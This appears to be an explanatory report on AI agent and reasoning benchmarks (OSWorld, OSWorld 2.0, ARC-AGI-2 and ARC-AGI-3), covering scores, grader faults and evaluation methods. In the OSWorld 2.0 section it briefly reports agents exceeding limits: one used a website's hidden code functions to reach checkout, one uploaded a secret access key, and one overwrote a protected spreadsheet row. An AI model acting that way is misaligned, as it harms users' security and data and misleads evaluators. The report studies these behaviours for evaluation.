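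| Pointer Agent with Claude Opus 4.7 | Composite | May 2026 | 83.6% |
| Intelligence-Indeed Agent | Composite | July 2026 | 90.2% |

The best single model scored 86.0% and the best composite system 90.2%. All the composite systems in the table could run code directly, while the single models had only the screen, mouse and keyboard. The two Claude models at the top had one run each. Fable 5's lead over Opus 5 could be chance, since the margin of error on 361 tasks is about ±3.6 points.

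A system built around a model can score far higher than the model alone. OpenAI's o3 scored 23.0% alone and 56.0% inside the Agent S2.5 system. Some systems also attempt each task several times and choose the best attempt. Agent S3 with GPT-5 scored 62.6% with one attempt per task and 69.9% with ten.

Anthropic reports a score of 83.5% for Claude Opus 4.8, which it released in May 2026. The model isn't in the official list. Steel.dev describes the score as an average of several runs on the 361 tasks, with up to 100 steps and a harness revised by Anthropic. Self-reported scores aren't necessarily inflated. For example, Steel.dev gives 85.0% for Claude Fable 5, one point below the official result.

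Part of the rise in scores since 2024 comes from the higher step limit. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 42.9% with 15 steps, the limit in the first tests, and 62.9% with 100.

### Tasks that need little clicking

Epoch AI reviewed OSWorld when the best scores were just under 70%. One reviewer classified every task and another checked a random sample. They found that almost half of the tasks need little or no use of the graphical interface (the windows, menus and buttons that people normally click on).

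About 15% of the tasks can be done in a terminal, a window for typing commands. In some of these, the user asks for it, as when LibreOffice has frozen and the user wants to close it from the command line. In others, the terminal is just quicker. For example, installing a VS Code extension from a file takes one typed command or several clicks.

In another 30% of tasks, the agent can replace most of the clicking with a script. One task is to fill every blank cell in part of a spreadsheet with the value from the cell above. A person would do this in LibreOffice, but an agent can look at the screen to see which file is open, then edit it with a few lines of Python. During one task, Claude Sonnet 4 installed Python packages for handling spreadsheets, although its harness provided no separate tool for running code.

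Completing a task with a script is a sensible way to use a computer, and OSWorld's graders rightly accept it. But this means a higher score may reflect better programming rather than better use of the screen. An agent that scores well by writing scripts could still struggle with a program that can only be controlled through buttons and menus.

### Unclear instructions and faulty graders

Epoch AI also found that working out what the user meant was often the hardest part of a task. One task is to align the first text box on three slides to the right, centre and left respectively. This could mean moving the box or aligning the text inside it. On two of the slides, the box is part of a group, so "the first textbox" could mean the whole group or only the top box.

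The correct answer is to align the text in the top box. One of Epoch AI's reviewers thought the instruction was hopelessly ambiguous, while the other guessed correctly. An agent can fail this task even if it knows how to do everything the user might have meant.

Epoch AI doesn't estimate how many tasks are ambiguous, but argues from the human score that at most 28% are. The share could be higher, because the students could have guessed correctly on some ambiguous tasks, as one of the reviewers did.

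About 10% of the tasks have errors that make them invalid. Some graders are too strict. In one task, the user asks for hire cars at Boston's airport from the 10th to the 11th of the next month, sorted by number of seats. The grader also requires the pick-up and drop-off times to be noon, which the user never mentioned, so an agent that finds the right cars but chooses 10 a.m. fails.

Other graders are too lax. In one task, the user can't click on the right cell because the spreadsheet is too large on the screen, and asks the agent to zoom out a little. The zoom level starts at 260%, and the grader checks only that it has gone down, so an agent passes even if it zooms out to 10%, which would make the spreadsheet unusable.

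Sometimes the reference answer is wrong. In a task to calculate a median price, the reference file contains 24.93, but Epoch AI calculated 25.27. Some instructions also don't clearly ask the agent to do anything. In one task, a user whose browser always opens an unwanted website asks, "What should I do?" An agent that explains the solution without changing the setting fails the task, even though it answered the question.

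An error rate of 10% would mean about 36 faulty tasks, and Intelligence-Indeed Agent failed about 35. A higher score may still be possible, because lax graders make tasks easier rather than impossible, and XLANG Lab may have corrected some of the faults since the review.

### Changing websites and changing tasks

About 10% of the tasks also depend on live websites. In one, the agent must find the cheapest hotel in New York for the next weekend on TripAdvisor. The grader looks for elements at exact positions in the page's code, so a redesign of the site could make the task impossible to pass.

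XLANG Lab had seen many such failures by 2025. The website speedtest.net had removed a download option that one task required, and other sites had started to block agents or ask them to prove they were human. AI companies and other users had reported about 300 problems, and a team of around ten people spent two months fixing them.

Some problems came from setup scripts and graders rather than websites. In one task, the agent must paste a picture at the cursor's position in a document. The setup script pressed the down key eight times to put the cursor on the ninth line, but sometimes did so before the document had finished loading, so the agent started with the cursor in the wrong place. In another task, the user wants double spacing in the first two paragraphs. The grader had rejected some correct answers because of the empty line between the paragraphs, which an agent can reasonably change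 or leave alone.

XLANG Lab says it mainly changed the graders and edited instructions only when necessary, so that scores would stay comparable. Epoch AI describes a larger revision that changed most of the instructions as well as the graders. It also found that the lab had changed another 10% of the instructions since July 2025.

These corrections make the benchmark fairer, but they can also raise an agent's score when the agent hasn't improved. GPT-4's 12.24% and the human 72.36% both come from the original tasks, so comparing either with a score from 2026 reflects changes in the test as well as in the agents. Many people call both the original and corrected versions "OSWorld". OSWorld 2.0, which has much longer tasks and partial scores, is a separate benchmark.

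The effect is probably smaller for results since the revision. The best single-model score in the table rose by 42 points between July 2025 and August 2026. Even if every task in the 10% with new instructions had gone from impossible to solved, that would explain only about 10 points. Changes to graders or websites, and any edits after Epoch AI's review, could explain more, but most of the rise must have another cause, such as better models.

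According to XLANG Lab, some testers caused further confusion by privately altering tasks to get higher scores, and few had any reason to report the faults they found. For an official result, the lab now runs the agent itself or reviews records from an institution it trusts.

### Correct work marked as failure

The audit by Dong and colleagues, published after the July 2025 revision, shows that the benchmark still had faults. They examined 57 failed attempts by three agents on OSWorld-Verified and found that 10 (17.5%) weren't the agent's fault. In eight of these (14.0%), the agent had completed the task in a way that the grader didn't recognise. The other two (3.5%) failed because the task was broken. In one, the agent had to find the battery percentage on a virtual machine that had no battery information.

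The other 47 were genuine failures. Dong and colleagues classified 122 such failures across the five benchmarks in their audit. Clicking in the wrong place was no longer a common cause, explaining only 9 of them. In 36, the agent kept repeating an action that had no effect. One agent, on a benchmark of office websites, clicked the same button 27 times while the page didn't change.

Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.5%, so it failed 16.5% of the tasks, or about 60 of 361. If 17.5% of those failures were also mistaken, counting those roughly ten tasks as successes would raise the score by 2.9 points to 86.4%. Counting only the unrecognised solutions as successes and leaving out the broken tasks gives almost the same result, 86.3%.

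This calculation is only an illustration. With a sample of 57, the true share of mistaken failures could be from about 10% to 29%, which would add between 1.6 and 4.8 points.

The share of mistaken failures may also differ for Opus 4.8, because the sample came from other agents. If those agents had scored 60%, for example, mistaken failures would make up 17.5% of the remaining 40%, or 7% of all tasks. If Opus 4.8 were wrongly failed on the same tasks, they would account for 7 of its 16.5 points of failure, and its corrected score would be about 90%. But a stronger agent might be better at guessing what a strict grader will accept, and so lose fewer points this way.

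The audit covered only failures, and a few undeserved successes would cancel the correction. If about 3.5% of Opus 4.8's recorded successes were undeserved, such as passing a task by zooming out to 10%, its true score would still be about 83.5%.

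## OSWorld 2.0: office work lasting an hour or more

By mid-2026, the best agents completed more than 80% of the tasks in OSWorld, but half of the benchmark's tasks take a person about two minutes or less. XLANG Lab announced a successor, OSWorld 2.0, on 26 June 2026. According to *OSWORLD 2.0* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), the 108 new tasks take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, and about 70% take more than an hour.

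These times are approximate. Two annotators each gave a range for every task, such as 2 to 5 hours, and the researchers combined the midpoints. Two people also completed each task to check that it was possible. But Yuan and colleagues don't report how often people succeed, so there is no human score to compare with the agents' scores.

### Tasks that change along the way

The tasks include filing medical insurance claims, applying for visas, editing videos and modelling machine parts from drawings. About three-quarters involve at least two programs or web services. Annotators trained by the project team proposed and built about 90% of the tasks. They learned the software from tutorials, documentation and their own experiments. Interviews with practitioners produced good ideas but were too expensive to use for more than a few tasks. The tasks therefore resemble professional work but aren't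 a representative sample of it.

Changes to live websites broke many tasks in the original OSWorld. To avoid this, Yuan and colleagues host 31 websites themselves, many of which imitate familiar services. MailHub stands in for Gmail, TeamChat for Slack and VaultBank for an online bank. The test software loads prepared data into each site before a run and reads the site's contents afterwards.

Hosting the websites also lets the researchers change a task while the agent is working. In one task, the agent has to fill in a purchase-order form for an accountant, following rules that a manager has posted in TeamChat. While the agent is reading the requests, new messages arrive. One makes an exception for a camera, and a later one raises the limit for hardware from $1,000 to $2,000 and changes the approved supplier. An agent that reads the channel only at the start will follow outdated rules.

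In other tasks, the agent has to ask the user for missing information. A language model plays the user and answers from a fixed set of facts. In one task, the user wants help with a student visa application that requires proof of $18,000, but the bank certificate shows only $12,000. One agent noticed the shortfall and asked for a new certificate. It then questioned the replacement, which was in a hidden folder and had the same account number and deposit date as the original.

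New messages matter in only 10 of the 108 tasks, and asking the user matters in only 6, so an agent's overall score is weak evidence of how well it handles either.

### An expense claim in 493 steps

In another task, a user has attended the NeurIPS conference and given a talk at Stanford, and wants to claim the costs of registration, flights and accommodation. The travel policy is already open on the screen. In one recorded run, the agent worked as follows:

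1. It read the policy, which gives an account code for each type of expense, such as 10120 for conference airfare.
2. It opened the receipts in MailHub. One listed four nights at $461.50, a service fee and taxes, and the agent had to pick out the total of $2,353.99.
3. It found the user's employee number and cost centre in an earlier expense report, because neither the instructions nor the emails contained them.
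4. It compared the receipts for flights and accommodation with the charges in VaultBank.
5. It wrote a Python script that put screenshots of the evidence into three documents.
6. It filled in five expense lines, attached the documents, chose an approver and submitted the claim.

The submitted claim had errors in the location for the daily allowance and lacked a few required images. The run earned a partial score of 76% but failed under binary scoring.

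### How the grader decides

When the agent stops, the grader compares the final state of the machine and websites with a list of checkpoints. Tasks have about 27 checkpoints on average, and the agent can meet them in any order. Each checkpoint counts toward the partial score according to its weight.

Most checks are ordinary code that inspects files or website data. Code can't easily check whether an edited image looks right or an email suits its context, so a language model answers yes-or-no questions for checkpoints like these. Its answers determine 11.53% of the total score, and never more than half of the score for any one task. Yuan and colleagues compared four language models with human graders on results from 20 tasks. They chose Claude Sonnet 4.6, which agreed with the humans on 98.5% of checkpoints.

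An error rate of 1.5% on about a ninth of the score would change the average partial score by less than 0.2 points. The binary score is more sensitive, because one wrong verdict can fail a whole task. If the model judged three checkpoints in every task, and all its errors were rejections of correct work, it would fail about 4% of perfect solutions.

Before accepting a task, the researchers checked whether its grader would accept wrong answers or reject correct ones. A coding agent wrote tests for the grader, two people solved the task and reviewed the checkpoints, and several leading agents attempted it. Some graders were too lenient. For example, if a task asks for the shortest walking route, a grader that checks only the stops will also accept a driving route. Other graders rejected correct answers over harmless differences in formatting, in which case the researchers made the check more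 flexible, clarified the instructions or removed the task.

Some faults remained. Claude Opus 4.7 lost marks on the visa task because of how the grader standardised its answer, according to the researchers' notes. The researchers also had GPT-5.5 label the recorded runs, and people checked the labels. One label marks a possible mismatch between the agent's work and what the environment or grader recorded. It was applied to 43 of Opus 4.7's 108 runs and 46 of GPT-5.5's own. The label also covers expired logins and missing files, and the agent might have failed anyway, so these counts don't show how many correct solutions the grader rejected.

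Full marks can be misleading too. GPT-5.5 passed a hotel-booking task without using the page as a person would. It had trouble closing a moving advertisement, so it searched the website's code for hidden functions and used them to reach the checkout page. In another task, Claude Sonnet 4.6 earned full marks even though it had uploaded a secret access key along with the user's code. A separate safety check detected the key, but safety checks don't affect the score.

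### The first results

Yuan and colleagues allowed 500 steps per task. With batched actions, the agent can do several things in one step. Each model in the table used its highest reasoning setting, except Qwen 3.7-Plus, which ran without extended thinking.

| Model | Actions | Binary score | Partial score | Output tokens per task | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Batched | 20.6% | 54.8% | 224,000 | $72 |
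| Claude Opus 4.7 | Batched | 18.2% | 48.9% | 150,000 | $34 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Single | 13.9% | 49.1% | 150,500 | $36 |
| GPT-5.5 | Batched | 13.0% | 49.5% | 37,100 | $26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Single | 8.3% | 41.5% | 185,900 | $22 |
| Qwen 3.7-Plus | Single | 2.8% | 21.5% | 28,900 | $4 |

Opus 4.8 completed about 22 tasks and GPT-5.5 completed 14, but GPT-5.5 used a sixth as many output tokens. Raising the step limit from 150 to 300 or 500 didn't help GPT-5.5 complete more tasks. Its binary score was 13.0% at all three limits, according to Steel.dev's *OSWorld 2.0* page (2026).

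### Why the two scores are so far apart

Suppose every task has 27 checkpoints and an agent has an independent 95% chance of meeting each one. Its partial score will average 95%, but it will complete only about 25% of the tasks (0.95²⁷).

Opus 4.8 completed one task in five, far more than the roughly one in 11 million expected if it had an independent 54.8% chance of passing each checkpoint. The checkpoints it passed must therefore be concentrated in certain tasks. This makes sense because checkpoints depend on each other. An agent that understands the whole task will pass most of them, while one that misreads the travel policy may get several expense lines wrong.

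The two scores together also show how far agents got on the tasks they didn't finish. Completed tasks contributed 20.6 points to Opus 4.8's partial score of 54.8%. The other 34.2 points came from the 79.4% of tasks it left incomplete, so it averaged 43% on those (34.2/79.4). By the same calculation, GPT-5.5 averaged 42%. Most of Opus 4.8's lead in the partial score therefore comes from finishing more tasks.

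The scores can move in opposite directions. Between medium and maximum reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.6's partial score rose from 33.9% to 41.5%, but the number of tasks it completed fell from ten to nine.

### Why agents fail

Yuan and colleagues argue that agents now fail mainly because they lose track of instructions, miss new messages, guess when they should ask the user, and submit work without checking it, rather than because they can't click or write code. Less than 7% of the agents' activity went to recovering from mistakes or repairing them.

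On the purchase-order task, GPT-5.5 edited the spreadsheet file's code directly and overwrote a protected row. Opus 4.7 preserved the row but missed a late approval.

*LongHorizon-Harness* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for this diagnosis. Its harness keeps a written record of what the agent has done and what remains. A separate auditor, using the same model, inspects the machine before the harness marks anything complete. Qwen 3.7-Plus completed nine tasks with this harness, up from three in the original test. However, it also had separate command-line tools and used 3.6 times as many output tokens, so better record-keeping may not explain the whole gain.

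Agents working from screenshots can also fail when something on the screen moves, as when they click where the advertisement on the hotel site used to be. This is one reason tasks that are quick for people aren't always easy for agents. Of the tasks that take people less than 30 minutes, only 11% were easy for agents, meaning that the average partial score across five models was above 70%.

Success also falls with task length. GPT-5.5 completed 24% of the tasks that take people less than 45 minutes, but none of the 17 longest, which take more than 163 minutes. Yuan and colleagues call task length "a hard limit for current agents", but these 17 failures are weak evidence for that, because an agent with a true success rate of 16% would have about a 5% chance of failing all 17.

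### Scores since June

Later scores are higher, but leaderboards don't all report the same measure. Epoch AI charts the binary score, while Steel.dev and Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026) rank systems by partial score. Steel.dev argues the partial score separates systems better. It is also sometimes the only score available. OpenAI, for example, didn't publish the binary score when it launched GPT-5.6 Sol.

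The tasks can also differ. Yuan and colleagues used the 24 June release and warn that scores are comparable only within one release, because repairs to tasks, websites or software can change the scores. *RSIAgent* (Zhu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) used an offline subset of 82 tasks from an August release.

Leaving out tasks can change a score considerably. With single actions, Opus 4.7 had a binary score of 13.9% on all 108 tasks but 20.6% on a subset of 34 that Ma and colleagues used.

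The table also includes results from Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard as of November 2026. Snorkel AI is a data company that helped with the benchmark.

| System | Binary score | Partial score | Tasks | Listed by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | Full set, June release | Yuan et al. |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.34% | 62.72% | Release not stated | Snorkel AI |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 39.25% | 69.56% | Release not stated | Snorkel AI |
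| Claude Opus 5, higher entry | 44.33% | 77.67% | Release not stated | Snorkel AI |
| Claude Opus 5, lower entry | 31.43% | 68.31% | Release not stated | Snorkel AI |
| Claude Opus 5 | Not given | 70.6% | Release not stated | Yutori |
| GPT-6 Astra | Not given | 72.6% | Offline subset, according to Zhu et al. | Yutori |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Not given | 77.9% | Release not stated | Yutori |
| RSIAgent | 42.68% | 78.98% | Offline subset, August release | Zhu et al. |

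Snorkel AI's two entries for Claude Opus 5 in the table both used maximum reasoning and batched actions, but their binary scores differ by 13 points. Snorkel AI doesn't explain why. Even the lower entry scores well above Opus 4.8 on both measures, which suggests real progress, although a different release could account for some of it.

The higher entry, 44.33%, probably leaves out some tasks. A single run on all 108 tasks can't produce that score, because completing 47 gives 43.52% and completing 48 gives 44.44%. Completing 43 of 97 tasks would give 44.33%, and counting the 11 missing tasks as failures would lower the score to 39.8%. An average over many runs could also produce 44.33%.

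GPT-6 Astra's 72.6% is a self-reported partial score, so it can't be ranked with binary scores such as Opus 5's 44.33%. Comparing it with Opus 5's partial score of 77.67% is also unreliable, because the two models probably attempted different tasks. Zhu and colleagues list Astra's score under the 82 offline tasks, but their table doesn't reliably show which tasks each model attempted, since it also puts Opus 4.8's June results on the full set (54.8% and 20.6%) under that heading.

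RSIAgent, which combines the models GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, has the highest partial score in the table, but it had the advantage of practising before the test. It generated its own practice exercises, using the test tasks as a guide, and kept its notes for the test. Without this practice, its partial score was 71.97% and it completed 31 of the 82 tasks instead of 35.

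## ARC-AGI-2: inferring a rule from a few examples

ARC-AGI-2 is a set of puzzles made of coloured grids. The solver sees a few pairs of grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies that rule to a new grid. It tests reasoning rather than agentic work, because the model has no tools and only returns a grid. AI companies still publish the scores alongside those of agent benchmarks. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) lists Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI among those that reported ARC-AGI results for their models in 2025.

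### Intelligence as efficiency

François Chollet, then at Google, published the first version of the puzzles in 2019, along with a theory of what they should measure. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019), he argues that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because a developer can produce skill with built-in knowledge or training data. A person who plays chess well had to learn the game, which suggests they could learn other things too. A chess program may be able to do nothing else, and its skill reflects the intelligence of its programmers.

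He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system turns its existing knowledge and its experience into skill at unfamiliar tasks. If two systems start with the same knowledge and get the same amount of practice on tasks they couldn't prepare for, the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent.

A test based on this definition has to control for the knowledge and practice that people and machines bring to it. Chollet's puzzles therefore assume only what psychologists call Core Knowledge, a few ideas that people are born with or pick up very early. These ideas are that objects hold together and don't vanish, that some things move towards goals, that small groups can be counted and compared, and that shapes have symmetries, insides and outsides. The puzzles involve no language or facts about the world. Each has its own rule and only a few examples, so practice on one should help little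 with the next. People write the puzzles by hand because a developer who figured out how a puzzle-generating program worked could solve every puzzle it produced.

### One puzzle, from examples to answer

In one ARC-AGI-2 task, some coloured rectangles with holes act as a key. Every other shape must take the colour of the rectangle with the same number of holes. The puzzle below uses the same idea but is invented and much smaller. Each number stands for a colour, with 0 for the empty background and 5 for grey. Models receive the grids as numbers like these, while people see colours.

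| | Input, top row | Input, bottom row | Output, top row | Output, bottom row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | 2 0 3 3 0 | 5 5 0 5 0 | 2 0 3 3 0 | 3 3 0 2 0 |
| Example 2 | 1 1 0 4 0 | 5 5 0 0 5 | 1 1 0 4 0 | 1 1 0 0 4 |
| Test | 8 8 0 6 0 4 4 4 | 5 0 5 5 5 0 5 5 | ? | ? |

A solver could reason as follows:

1. The top row never changes, and each grey shape in the bottom row takes a colour from the top row.
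2. Position doesn't decide which colour. The left-hand shape takes the right-hand colour in the first example but the left-hand colour in the second.
3. Size does. A single grey cell takes the colour of the single cell above, and a pair takes the colour of the pair.
4. The test grid has a shape of three cells, which neither example contains, but the rule extends to it.

The answer is a grid whose top row is 8 8 0 6 0 4 4 4 and whose bottom row is 6 0 4 4 4 0 8 8. The solver must also choose the size of the grid, which is wider here than in the examples. If one of the 16 cells is wrong, the whole grid is wrong. ARC-AGI-2 allows two attempts per test grid, one fewer than Chollet's original rules allowed.

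Real tasks are harder to take in at a glance. Grids can be up to 30 cells high and 30 wide, with ten colours.

### What changed from ARC-AGI-1

By 2024 the original set, now called ARC-AGI-1, had several known weaknesses. Chollet and colleagues report that the best entry in a 2020 competition solved 20% of the hidden tasks, but all the entries together solved 49%, mostly by brute-force search through huge numbers of simple programs. The organisers had also reused the same 100 hidden tasks in four competitions and given out roughly 10,000 scores on them, so teams could gradually tune their systems to those tasks. In late 2024 a preview version of OpenAI's o3 scored 88%, at an estimated cost of $20,000 per task.

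ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, keeps the format but combines rules in ways that are harder to find by trial and error. Chollet and colleagues give four kinds of difficulty:

- **Several rules at once.** In one task, the solver cuts out a framed area, resizes the coloured objects and fits each one into the hole of the same shape.
- **Steps that depend on each other.** The solver places objects one after another, and the position of each depends on the one before.
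- **Rules that depend on context.** Shapes stack up on the left or the right, depending on the colour of their outline.
- **Symbols defined inside the puzzle**, such as the rectangles with holes.

People took 2.7 minutes per task on average. ARC Prize's later paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives about five minutes, against 30 seconds for ARC-AGI-1.

The three evaluation sets (public, semi-private and private) have 120 tasks each and are matched in difficulty. People's average accuracy on them differs by no more than one percentage point, so scores on the private and semi-private sets are roughly comparable. A separate public training set is easier. It has 1,000 tasks according to eWeek's *New AI Benchmark ARC-AGI-2 ‘Significantly Raises the Bar for AI’*, but 400 according to the *ARC Prize 2025* report.

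ARC Prize publishes the cost per task beside each score because Chollet's theory is about efficiency. The Decoder reported at launch that people cost about $17 per task, while a low-effort version of o3 cost about $200 per task and solved 4% of them. Cost per task only partly measures efficiency as Chollet defines it, because it covers the computing used during the test but not the training data, which is the experience his definition is mainly about.

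### What the human scores mean

The competing human baselines mentioned earlier answer different questions.

| Figure | What it describes |
|---|---|
| 100% | Share of evaluation tasks that at least two people solved |
| 75% | Successful attempts, aggregated by task, on the tasks ARC Prize kept |
| 66% | Successful attempts at individual test grids, on the tasks ARC Prize kept |
| 62% | Successful attempts at individual test grids, including tasks ARC Prize rejected |
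| 60% | Average test-taker, according to ARC Prize's launch announcement |
| 53% or lower | A LessWrong post's estimate for the average person on the semi-private tasks |

The figure is 100% because ARC Prize rejected any task that fewer than two people had solved in two attempts. According to ARC Prize, about nine or ten people tried each task, so a task that only two of nine people solved (22%) would stay in the set. The figure shows that the tasks are fair, but nobody has shown that one person can solve them all.

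The averages may understate what people can do. Chollet and colleagues counted any view of a task longer than five seconds as an attempt, so a person who looked briefly at a hard task and moved on was recorded as failing it. The 407 participants worked in 90-minute sessions and earned $5 for each task they solved, which gave them a reason to skip tasks that would take long.

*ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* also points out that it is unclear which tasks the 60% covers. If it includes the easier training tasks, the average on the evaluation tasks would be lower.

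Human scores for ARC-AGI-1 add to the confusion. Two people who attempted its private tasks scored 97% and 98%. In an independent study described in the same post, 1,729 people recruited online averaged 76% on the training tasks and 64% on the public evaluation tasks. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 82 approaches, gives 77% for the evaluation tasks, which appears to be the training figure.

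### From 3% to over 90%

The best score in Chollet and colleagues' May 2025 table was 3.0%, shared by o3 at medium effort and the smaller o3-mini at high effort. Chollet and colleagues regard any score under 5% as noise. ARC Prize (2025) reports that when the results of the 2025 contest came out, the best verified score for a commercial model on its own was 37.6%, for Claude Opus 4.5. Vahdati and colleagues give 84.6% for Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think in February 2026.

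Scores have since risen further. GPT-5.6 Sol reportedly reached 92.5% in July 2026, and OpenAI reports 95.0% for GPT-6 Astra. On 120 tasks, the difference between those scores is three tasks, too few to show that Astra is better.

The table compares systems for which a cost is available. The last column divides the cost per task by the score.

| System | Score | Cost per task | Cost per task solved |
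|---|---|---|---|
| NVARC, winner of the 2025 contest | 24.0% | $0.20 | $0.83 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31% | $0.81 | $2.61 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | $2.20 | $5.85 |
| GPT-5.2, highest effort | 52.9% | $1.90 | $3.59 |
| Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's harness | 54% | $31 | $57 |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think | 84.6% | $13.62 | $16 |

A score of 84.6% on 120 tasks works out to 101.5 tasks, so ARC Prize evidently gives half credit when a model solves one of a task's two test grids. It gives no credit for a grid that is nearly right.

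NVARC, a team from NVIDIA, scored far lower than Deep Think but worked under much tighter limits. Contest entries run on four modest graphics processors for up to 12 hours, without internet access, so they can't call a commercial model. The Decoder put the limit at about $50 of computing per entry, or about 21 cents for each of the 240 tasks an entry has to attempt. NVARC's model has 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), and the team built it only for these puzzles. Deep Think is a general-purpose model that cost 68 times as much per task. The contest's grand prize required a score of 85%, and nobody won it in 2025.

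### Refinement loops and practice puzzles

Chollet, Knoop and colleagues attribute much of the progress in 2025 to refinement loops, in which a system proposes a rule, tries it on the example pairs, and uses the errors to improve it until it reproduces every example. In the invented puzzle above, a first guess might be that each shape takes the colour at the same end of the top row. This works for the second example but fails on the first, so the system looks for another rule. The system can check its own guesses because the examples come with their answers, but a rule that fits all the examples can still fail on the test grid.

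Developers have built such loops in several ways:

- **Improving a written rule.** Two prize-winning systems generate many candidate rules, test them and build on the best ones. Jeremy Berman's system writes the rules in ordinary language, and E. Pang's writes them in Python.
- **Adjusting the network.** In test-time training, a system briefly retrains its network on a puzzle's own examples before answering. NVARC and the winners of the 2024 contest both did this. The Tiny Recursive Model, with only 7 million parameters, revises a draft answer up to 16 times and scores 8%.
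- **Reasoning for longer.** Commercial models check and correct themselves as they write out their reasoning. On one ARC-AGI-1 task, Gemini 3 Pro used 96 tokens (short pieces of text) and Deep Think used 138,000.
- **Adding a loop around a finished model.** The company Poetiq's harness raised Gemini 3 Pro from 31% to 54%. The extra 23 points cost about $30 more per task, or roughly $131 for each additional task solved.

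NVARC also trained its model on synthetic puzzles, which a computer generates in the style of the real ones. According to Vahdati and colleagues, the 2025 winners needed hundreds of thousands of synthetic examples to reach 24%.

*ARC-AGI-3* describes a simple method that a large AI company could use to go much further. A model invents new puzzles, solves them, keeps the solutions that check out, trains on the reasoning behind them, and repeats the process. After millions of puzzles, a hidden task may look much like one the model has already practised, even if nobody leaked it. Chollet had tried to rule this out in 2019 by aiming for a test that nobody could practise for, with puzzles that a computer couldn't easily mass-produce.

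### Better reasoning or more practice?

The rise from 3% to over 90% could mean that models have become better at reasoning in general, or that developers have optimised them heavily for one kind of puzzle.

The timing of the gains is some evidence for general reasoning. Models that answer without extended reasoning still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026, despite years of growth in their size and training data. Scores rose sharply only with models that reason at length, and in 2025 AI reasoning systems also reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad and a perfect score in a leading programming contest. Practice on grid puzzles wouldn't explain those results. But computers can check answers in mathematics and programming, as they can for grid puzzles, so developers can train models intensively on each of the three separately. Progress in all three is therefore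 consistent with either general reasoning or separate training.

ARC Prize itself believes that models have overfitted to ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, meaning they do better on these puzzles than their general ability would allow. Its evidence is a line in Gemini 3 Deep Think's reasoning that refers to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)". These match ARC's colour code, but the prompt contained only numbers and didn't mention ARC. The model had clearly seen ARC material in training, but this is weak evidence that it was trained heavily on such puzzles, because the colour code has been public since 2019. ARC Prize says it can't tell whether the overfitting was deliberate or how much it raised scores.

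Vahdati and colleagues found that scores fell by a factor of two to three from ARC-AGI-1 to ARC-AGI-2 across all the approaches they surveyed, and they conclude that AI systems have a fundamental weakness in combining rules. Some fall is to be expected, because ARC Prize deliberately made the second test harder. The best models in the same survey also fell much less. Claude Opus 4.6 went from 93.0% to 68.8%, and Gemini 3 Deep Think from just over 96% to 84.6%.

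*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the possibility that the benchmark measures aptitude for one class of abstract puzzle rather than general intelligence. This objection would apply even if no developer had practised on the puzzles. Chollet conceded in 2019 that nobody had established whether scores predict performance at anything else, and called his hopes for the test "highly speculative".

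One way to tell the two explanations apart is to change the puzzle format while keeping the required knowledge the same. General reasoning ability should carry over to the new format much better than practice at grid puzzles.

### ARC-AGI-3: games without instructions

ARC Prize made such a change in March 2026. ARC-AGI-3 consists of 135 small turn-based games on a 64-by-64 grid, 110 of them hidden. The player can press a few keys or click on a cell, but has to work out the controls, the rules and even the goal by acting and watching what happens. This makes ARC-AGI-3 closer to a test of agents than its predecessors, although a game is still far from office or software work.

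The score depends on how many actions the player needs. If the human baseline for a level is *h* actions and the model takes *a*, the model's score for that level is

(*h*/*a*)²

up to a cap slightly above full marks. A model that takes 20 actions where the baseline is 10 scores 25%. Testers stop a model once it has used five times the human number, so the lowest possible score for a completed level is about 4%. Later levels count for more than earlier ones. Thinking is free, because only actions in the game count. The measure is close to Chollet's idea of efficiency, since it records how much experience a player needed before succeeding.

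ARC Prize says people can solve 100% of the ARC-AGI-3 games, meaning that at least two of about ten people finished each one, the same standard as for ARC-AGI-2. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from ARC Prize's records that the average tester would score 48% on the public games. ARC Prize first used the second-best player on each level as the baseline. It later switched to the median player among those who finished the level, and also raised the cap. Together these changes added about half a point to scores, according to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*.

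The best model at launch, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. The same model had scored 68.8% on ARC-AGI-2, so little of its skill seemed to carry over. Part of the gap came from the way ARC Prize ran the test, however, so the drop supports the practice explanation less strongly than it first appeared to.

### One model, two scores

OpenAI examined the harness in July 2026, after GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8%, and found that it discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model had only its past moves and some brief notes, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part.

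After OpenAI changed two settings, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as much text. One setting kept the model's reasoning from turn to turn. The other, called compaction, summarised older material instead of deleting it.

When GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, ARC Prize tested it both ways and published the two sets of results on the same day. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness keeps its hidden reasoning and uses compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these results for the semi-private games (costs rounded to the nearest $100):

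| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost of run, Standard | Cost of run, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
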